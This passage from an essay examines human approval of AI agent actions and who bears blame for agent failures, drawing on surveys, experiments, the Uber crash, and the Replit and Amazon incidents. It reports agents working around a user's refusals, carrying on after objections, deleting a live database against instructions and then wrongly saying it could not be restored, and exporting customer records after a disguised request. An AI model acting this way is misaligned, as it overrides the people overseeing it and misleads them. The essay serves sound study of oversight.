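This strict screening was sensible but involved judgement. The researchers chose the 13-minute limit after noticing that completion times fell into two clusters, and it removed two-thirds of the social media responses that had passed the earlier checks. A different limit might have produced a different sample. However, the 13-minute limit removed nobody from Prolific, and the main results were in the same direction for Prolific and social media respondents.

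Sixty-four per cent of the developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools, with destructive commands in between.

| Developers | Often approved some type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 61% (64 of 105) |
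| Reviewed less of it carefully | 67% (65 of 97) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice | 70% (103 of 147) |
| Reported no incident or concern | 43% (20 of 46) |

The difference between careful code reviewers and the rest was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with careful reviewers having less than half the odds of approving actions without close review, or about 1.4 times the odds, so Wu and colleagues haven't shown that the two habits are unrelated. But most people who said they read code carefully still approved some actions without close review, so careful code reading doesn't guarantee close review of actions.

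More surprisingly, developers who knew of an incident were less careful. The survey doesn't show that warnings about agents are useless or make developers less careful, because it recorded everyone's answers at one time. A developer may have heard about an incident before or after forming the habit of quick approval. Someone who lets an agent do a lot may see more go wrong as a result, and people who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and face more requests. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents, but they couldn't adjust for workload or the kind of task. Some respondents may also tick more boxes and choose higher ratings than others, which would make unrelated answers appear related.

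Approving a request without close review is not always a mistake. A developer may have seen the same harmless command a hundred times. She may also have stopped reading requests because she watches the agent's output instead, as 57 per cent said they did. Anthropic's usage data fits this second explanation, which Wu and colleagues offer as a possibility and leave for others to test.

The developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't appear to compensate by reading requests more closely. They tended to approve more actions without close review, in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type that the researchers compared. They were also no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20 per cent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, which means few made up for a quick approval by checking a record later.

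Wu and colleagues also asked developers to rate how much autonomy they gave AI in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1 per cent. The other 70 per cent includes measurement error and each person's habits with particular activities. The researchers advise teams to agree on permissions instead of leaving them to each developer.

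### Counting the mistakes people catch

Dissanayake and colleagues put mistakes into a coding agent's work and counted how many of them people fixed. Each of the 36 participants used the agent on two rounds of three short Python tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, failed visibly on another, and had a silent defect on the third, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, participants could read it, test it, edit it or question the agent.

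They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39 per cent. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

Participants went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often in ways that couldn't have revealed the defect, such as rerunning the example they already had. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't see what it meant.

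A reviewer at an approval gate only has to notice the fault and refuse, which in one respect is easier than fixing it. Participants recognised the defect in at least 30 cases, including four they noticed but failed to fix. At the 39 per cent rate, a clerk would catch about 16 of the distributor's forty mistakes. That is only a rough guide, because comparing supplier records is different from finding a bug. Even within the experiment, participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in the easiest task and 8 per cent in the hardest.

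The catch rate could be higher in ordinary work, because participants had nothing at stake and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. It could also be lower, because two-thirds of the tasks contained a fault, which should have made participants more suspicious than they would be of a real agent after months of good work. Suspicion may fade quickly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. That last group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

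The experiment tested review of finished work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval before an action, which is closer to what the distributor would need. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond those tasks. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of the actions that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94 per cent of the necessary ones.

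An action that nobody asked for isn't always harmful. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68 per cent of the unrequested actions. However, 12 of the 34 approved the permanent deletion.

The screen in Yan's experiment described each action in plain words, so participants could spot an unwanted one by remembering what they had asked for. The distributor's clerk would have a harder task, closer to that of the programmers with their silent defects. She did want duplicates deleted, but she couldn't tell from the request which forty were not duplicates.

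Neither experiment shows that approval is useless. An approval step that stops 40 or 60 per cent of mistakes before they do damage may be well worth having, especially if the damage would be permanent. But a builder who relies on approval alone should expect many mistakes to get through, each with a person on record as having approved it.

### Whether fewer, better-informed gates would work

Defenders of approval can reply that reviewers miss mistakes because they face too many requests and know too little about each. Reviewers might catch far more if the agent asked only about consequential actions and showed them what they needed to judge each one. This is plausible, though the evidence is mixed, and a sensible builder would design an approval step this way anyway.

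Yan compared three ways of deciding what the assistant could do. One group reviewed every action. Another reviewed only the ten actions that an AI model referred to them, including all seven unnecessary ones. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unnecessary actions blocked | Time spent deciding |
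|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| AI model refers some actions | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set beforehand | 10.9 on average | 40% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

People who saw ten requests blocked slightly less than those who saw 18, though the gap is small enough to be chance. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that fewer requests make people more careful. Still, the model removed eight requests without a clear loss of protection, which is a point in its favor. In a working day with hundreds of requests, it would remove many more, and the effect on people's attention might also be larger, but an 11-minute session can't measure that.

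The rules did worse mainly because people seldom used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to decide on each of those requests. They then approved 67 per cent of the unnecessary actions they saw, against 40 per cent in the group that reviewed every action. Writing a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who chose "never" for a kind of action didn't see those requests. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unnecessary actions they covered, a better record than any group of human reviewers achieved.

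Giving reviewers better information has had limited benefits. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. With an ordinary display of the agent's steps, participants missed small but important errors. With a new display that the researchers built to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could make human approval less reliable if it persuades reviewers to stop looking for errors.

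Some kinds of information may still help people review actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected "diffs", which show exactly what changed in a file, less often approved destructive commands and three other types of action without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. But careful people may also be more likely to look at diffs, so the researchers propose an experiment in which approval requests preview an action's effects.

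Telling reviewers what they missed produced the most promising result. Between rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Participants checked about as often as before, but they chose more revealing tests and understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone had done three tasks by then. A company could try this by planting known errors in an agent's work and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

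Knowledge of the work probably matters too. In a small sample, the seven programmers who rated themselves advanced in Python fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results support sending the distributor's requests to the accounts clerk rather than the engineer.

Human reviewers may also be most useful for the mistakes that software checks tend to miss. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of agents on three laboratory experiments and detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors that some of the agents made. Agents caught many of the other errors through code and logs. The person helped by checking whether results made physical sense, much as a clerk might catch a mistake by remembering that a supplier has a second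 warehouse.

Developers seem to want more than better approval requests. Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy and categorized 175 answers. Two-thirds mentioned reliability, and 59 per cent asked for agents whose actions people can limit, see or undo. The survey recorded these wishes but didn't test whether such agents cause less harm.

Catching a mistake also helps only if the agent then stops. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies reported failures, found that in 25 of 42 cases involving less autonomous agents, the agent carried on or did something worse after the user objected. These cases show that some users noticed the problem in time and still couldn't prevent the harm, though a collection of failures can't show how often this happens in normal use. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests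 from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and found another way to continue. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

The same collection includes a case with no approval gate. Someone sent a financial firm's agent a request worded to look like routine administration, and the agent exported 45,000 customer records before anyone saw the log. A gate would have given an employee a chance to refuse, but an employee approving dozens of ordinary requests that day might have let this one through. A limit on how many records the agent could export would have worked even if she was too tired to notice the problem.

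## Do the people who are blamed have control?

An approval gate records who approved each mistake. If the distributor's clerk approves the deletion of an active supplier, an investigator can find her approval in the log within minutes. It may take weeks to find out who at the software firm decided that the agent should match suppliers by name. The clerk is easier to blame, even if she had only ten minutes to check 300 records.

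Blame can go wrong because nobody deserves it (a responsibility gap) or because someone with little control takes it (a moral crumple zone).

### When nobody had enough control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that a person is responsible only for what she controls. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through an operating manual that specifies what the machine will do. If someone burns his house down while using a candle properly, he is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

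Machines that learn in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, and that nobody could have predicted what it would do that day. Such a lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of the design. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept harms for which it can't justly hold anyone responsible.

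He also anticipates the suggestion that a person should check the machine's work and take responsibility for it. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If every clinic had an expert to verify the results, he says, nobody would need the program. Similarly, the distributor bought an overnight agent because its staff didn't want to read the supplier list themselves.

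The argument is weaker for the maintenance agent than for the lift. The software firm couldn't have named the forty suppliers in advance, but a few test runs would have shown that the agent sometimes mistook branches for duplicates. The firm could also have foreseen that a permanent deletion would be hard to undo. Matthias allows in a footnote that a lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. That exception could cover much of what agent builders do, because they choose what to test, what to disclose and what the agent can destroy.

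The philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects the gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that responsibility takes several forms and that the ways people assign it are flexible enough to include new technology. Someone who does not deserve blame for a harm may still owe an explanation or have a duty to prevent further harm. This is persuasive about explanations, and the supplier whose account disappeared could certainly demand one from the distributor. But Matthias could answer that the supplier may also want someone to blame, and a good explanation might show that nobody was at fault.

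John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) considers decisions in which important values conflict and every option wrongs somebody. A doctor who must choose which of two patients gets the last ventilator might be troubled by that choice for years. Letting a machine choose could spare her some of that burden, but only if people don't then look for someone to blame. This defence doesn't apply to the distributor, which faced no such conflict. No important value required it to delete a live supplier, so a gap there would only protect people who could have done better.

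### When blame reaches the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) raises almost the opposite concern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator bears the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen by accident or by design.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Workers had left other valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. They inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks,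 the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage isolated their actions from the decisions that had shaped them. Designers had left essential information off the control panel. Managers had saved money on testing the valves and had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. A person who makes a real mistake can still be a crumple zone if she is also blamed for other people's mistakes.

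Responsibility gaps and crumple zones can reinforce each other. An organisation that can't find anyone at fault may blame whoever was closest, and Elish notes that press coverage can also put the blame there without anyone intending it.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes a standard with two conditions that an organisation can apply before anything goes wrong. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and its effects must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation. That person must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for what it does.

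The second condition is demanding because one person must satisfy both parts. The on-call engineer knew she was responsible for the servers, but not that the agent was deleting suppliers. A developer at the software firm may have understood the matching errors but thought they were the customer's problem. Cheong and colleagues ask whether a programmer who approves a large set of changes written by an agent has meaningful control in this sense. They leave the question open, but advise teams to record which agent and configuration produced each change and who approved it, and to keep each set of changes small enough for one reviewer to read. No software team has yet tested this advice. A record of who approved a change would help trace a decision, but it wouldn't give the approver the understanding that the condition also requires.

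### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, a car controlled by Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel. Her job, as Elish describes it, was to monitor the car's systems and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, published in November 2019, describes in unusual detail who had decided what.

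The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movements each time the category changed. It never identified her as a pedestrian, and its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It didn't determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

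Uber's engineers had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second at that point. They worried that false alarms would make it brake or swerve violently, so the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

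The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Uber said that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated twenty variations of Herzberg's movements with the emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in seventeen and slowed to below ten miles an hour in the other three.

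Vasquez was alone because Uber had gone from two operators per car to one the previous autumn. The second operator had logged events during the drive and could also watch for hazards. The Safety Board found that Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom reviewed the recordings to see whether the operators were watching the road.

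Vasquez wasn't monitoring the car for much of the trip. The Safety Board found that her personal phone, which was streaming a television programme, had distracted her, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Her lawyers disputed part of this, saying she had been listening to the programme and looking at a work device. The Board gave her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

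The legal consequences were far more lopsided. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company had already settled with members of Herzberg's family, so no court decided how far it was at fault. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

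Vasquez only partly fits Elish's definition, because she had some control. She could have looked up, but she had no say over the one-second delay, the disabled automatic braking or the empty seat beside her, and she was doing a job that people are known to do badly. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, kept the Volvo's automatic braking on and put a second operator back in the car, all of which it could have done before. Engineers and managers had understood the choices they were making, so there was no responsibility gap, but the operator was easier to hold legally responsible.

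### Replit's database and Amazon's outage

Two failures of coding agents in 2025 did much less harm, and the companies responded in nearly opposite ways. In both cases, an agent had permission to destroy something people were using.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a business community for software companies, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. He had told it not to change anything without his approval. It still deleted the application's live database, which by his account held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he found that he could.

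Replit's product had given the agent its access, and nothing in the product enforced the freeze Lemkin had told the agent to observe. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote publicly that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and offered a refund. He announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, make restoring data easier and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change code.

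Much of the published detail comes from Lemkin's posts, including screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This explanation is poor evidence of why it deleted anything, because an agent can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to the cause. Cheong and colleagues point out that a phrase such as "the agent decided" names no accountable person. The same is true of "the agent panicked". Masad's statement was more useful because it identified a design fault and the company that had to fix it.

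The Amazon case became public in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported on an outage from the previous December. According to people familiar with the matter, engineers at Amazon Web Services had let the company's Kiro agent change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. The agent chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, and the interruption lasted thirteen hours. The newspaper also reported that the engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval but hadn't needed it in this case.

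Amazon disputed this account in a public statement. It blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. The company said the event affected only one service in one region and denied the newspaper's report of a second incident affecting its cloud business. It nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

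| | Replit, July 2025 | Amazon, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the permission | Replit's product gave the agent access to live data, against the customer's instruction | An engineer ran the agent under a role with broader access than expected |
| Whom the company held responsible | Itself | The user, through misconfigured access controls |
| What it changed | Separate databases, easier restoring and a planning mode | Peer review for access to live systems, among other safeguards |
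| What remains uncertain | Why the agent ignored the instruction | How far the agent's own choice caused the outage |

The engineer may not be the right person to blame, although Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. Somebody at Amazon defined the role, and somebody allowed an agent to use it without a second approval. The engineer may have done neither. Peer review fixes a missing company procedure, and Amazon would have had less reason to change the rules for everyone else if the engineer's carelessness had been the whole problem.

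The agent's choice matters too. An engineer asked to fix a small fault would probably hesitate before deleting the whole environment, so giving an agent the same permissions as a person may carry different risks. It is unclear from the public accounts whether Kiro's behaviour was a defect or a reasonable response to its instructions. Amazon was both Kiro's builder and its customer, and by blaming the user it drew attention away from both roles. Replit could have made a similar argument, since its terms disclaim liability for generated code, but its unhappy customer had a large audience.

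### Whom people blame in experiments

Others besides companies blame the person working with the machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a team that processed bank loans and had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending them more than they could repay. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system. The text didn't show which member had caused the mistake. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

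Participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the other member was an AI system. The standardised difference, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers, ranged from 0.24 to 0.71. If the groups did not differ, a randomly chosen participant from the AI group would assign the human more responsibility than one from the other group 50 per cent of the time. This rises to about 57 per cent at a difference of 0.24 and about 69 per cent at 0.71.

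| Experiment | Participants | Whose responsibility they rated | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | 302 | Their own | 0.24 |
| Falsified financial information | 602, shared with the next row | Another employee's | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers | As above | Another employee's | 0.60 |
| Lending beyond borrowers' means | 296 | Their own | 0.52 |
| Discriminatory lending, repeated | 601, shared with the next row | Another employee's | 0.40 |
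| Discriminatory lending, repeated | As above | Their own | 0.46 |

Participants who imagined being on the team took more responsibility when they worked with an AI system than when they worked with a colleague, even though nothing in the story suggested the mistake was theirs. In the first experiment, they took an average of 48 out of 100 with the AI system and 41 with the colleague. They still put slightly more than half on the AI system, so responsibility shifted towards the human, but the human doesn't always get most of the blame.

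Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to a belief that an AI system is less free than a person to act independently. In the second experiment, ratings of that freedom statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But participants gave those ratings after assigning responsibility, so they may have been justifying an answer they had already given. The researchers found no sign that the effect came from feeling threatened by AI or thinking it lacked a mind. They didn't commit to an analysis in advance by preregistering the experiments. Every scenario concerned bank loans.

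Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, obtained a different pattern by telling participants who had done what. In their stories, Henry Brown uses a popular AI system, which hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In some versions he orders the hacking, in others he asks only for money quickly and the system chooses the method, and in others the system chooses even the goal. Participants in the UK and the US rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one didn't require excusing another. A fourth experiment, with 159 people in the final analysis, added the system's developer.

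| What happened | User's blame | AI system's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| The AI system chose the method | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| The AI system chose the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| The user ordered the hacking, and the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
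| The AI system chose the method, and the developer had skimped on testing | 36 | 68 | 82 |

In the last version, the developer was the furthest from the theft but received the most blame. The standardised difference in blame was 1.55 between developer and user, and 0.46 between developer and AI system. People also blamed the user less than in the matching story without a developer (36 against 50), although this time he had gone shopping and left the system unsupervised. This comparison is across two separate experiments and only just reached statistical significance, but it suggests that people blame an inattentive supervisor less once they know what the developer did.

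The developer was at fault in both stories, either for releasing a system it knew to be dangerous or for failing to test it properly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would judge a developer who had tested carefully and been unlucky. People also blamed a human more than an AI system for the same choice. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI system made the vague request for money and Brown chose to hack the accounts. Brown's blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for the AI system when it had made that choice, a standardised difference of 0.94.

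What participants knew about the cause of a mistake may explain why the two sets of experiments had different results. When participants didn't know who had caused the mistake, they tended to blame the human. When they knew that the AI system had chosen the method and the developer had neglected its tests, they blamed the user least. If this explanation is right, a good log protects the supervisor as well as the supplier. Nobody has tested it directly by giving the log to some participants and withholding it from others. All these participants were also responding to short fictional stories, whereas a manager who has to explain a real loss to the board has stronger reasons to find a culprit quickly.

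### What California's law rules out

California has removed one way of exploiting the responsibility gap. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue, as a defence, that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The text covers both builders and customers. If the supplier sued in California, neither the software firm nor the distributor could defend itself by saying that the agent had deleted the account on its own. Replit and Amazon couldn't use that defence either, though neither tried to in public.

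The act bars only that defence. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of other people or companies. The supplier would still have to prove the ordinary elements of its claim, such as that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty. The act doesn't make anyone automatically liable for what an agent does, and it contains no rule for dividing damages between a builder and a customer.

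Matthias's argument therefore still holds in a narrower form. A lift maker couldn't defend itself by saying that the lift had acted autonomously, but it could try to show that no reasonable manufacturer would have foreseen the executive's half-hour wait. The software firm would struggle to show this if its own tests had revealed that the agent confused branches with duplicates. A firm that had run no such tests might have less evidence against it, although the supplier could argue that the failure to test was negligent.

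The act also leaves room for a crumple zone, because it still allows evidence about other people's fault. The software firm could point out that the distributor's engineer had a stop button and didn't press it. A court would then have to ask whether anyone had told her there was a reason to press it.
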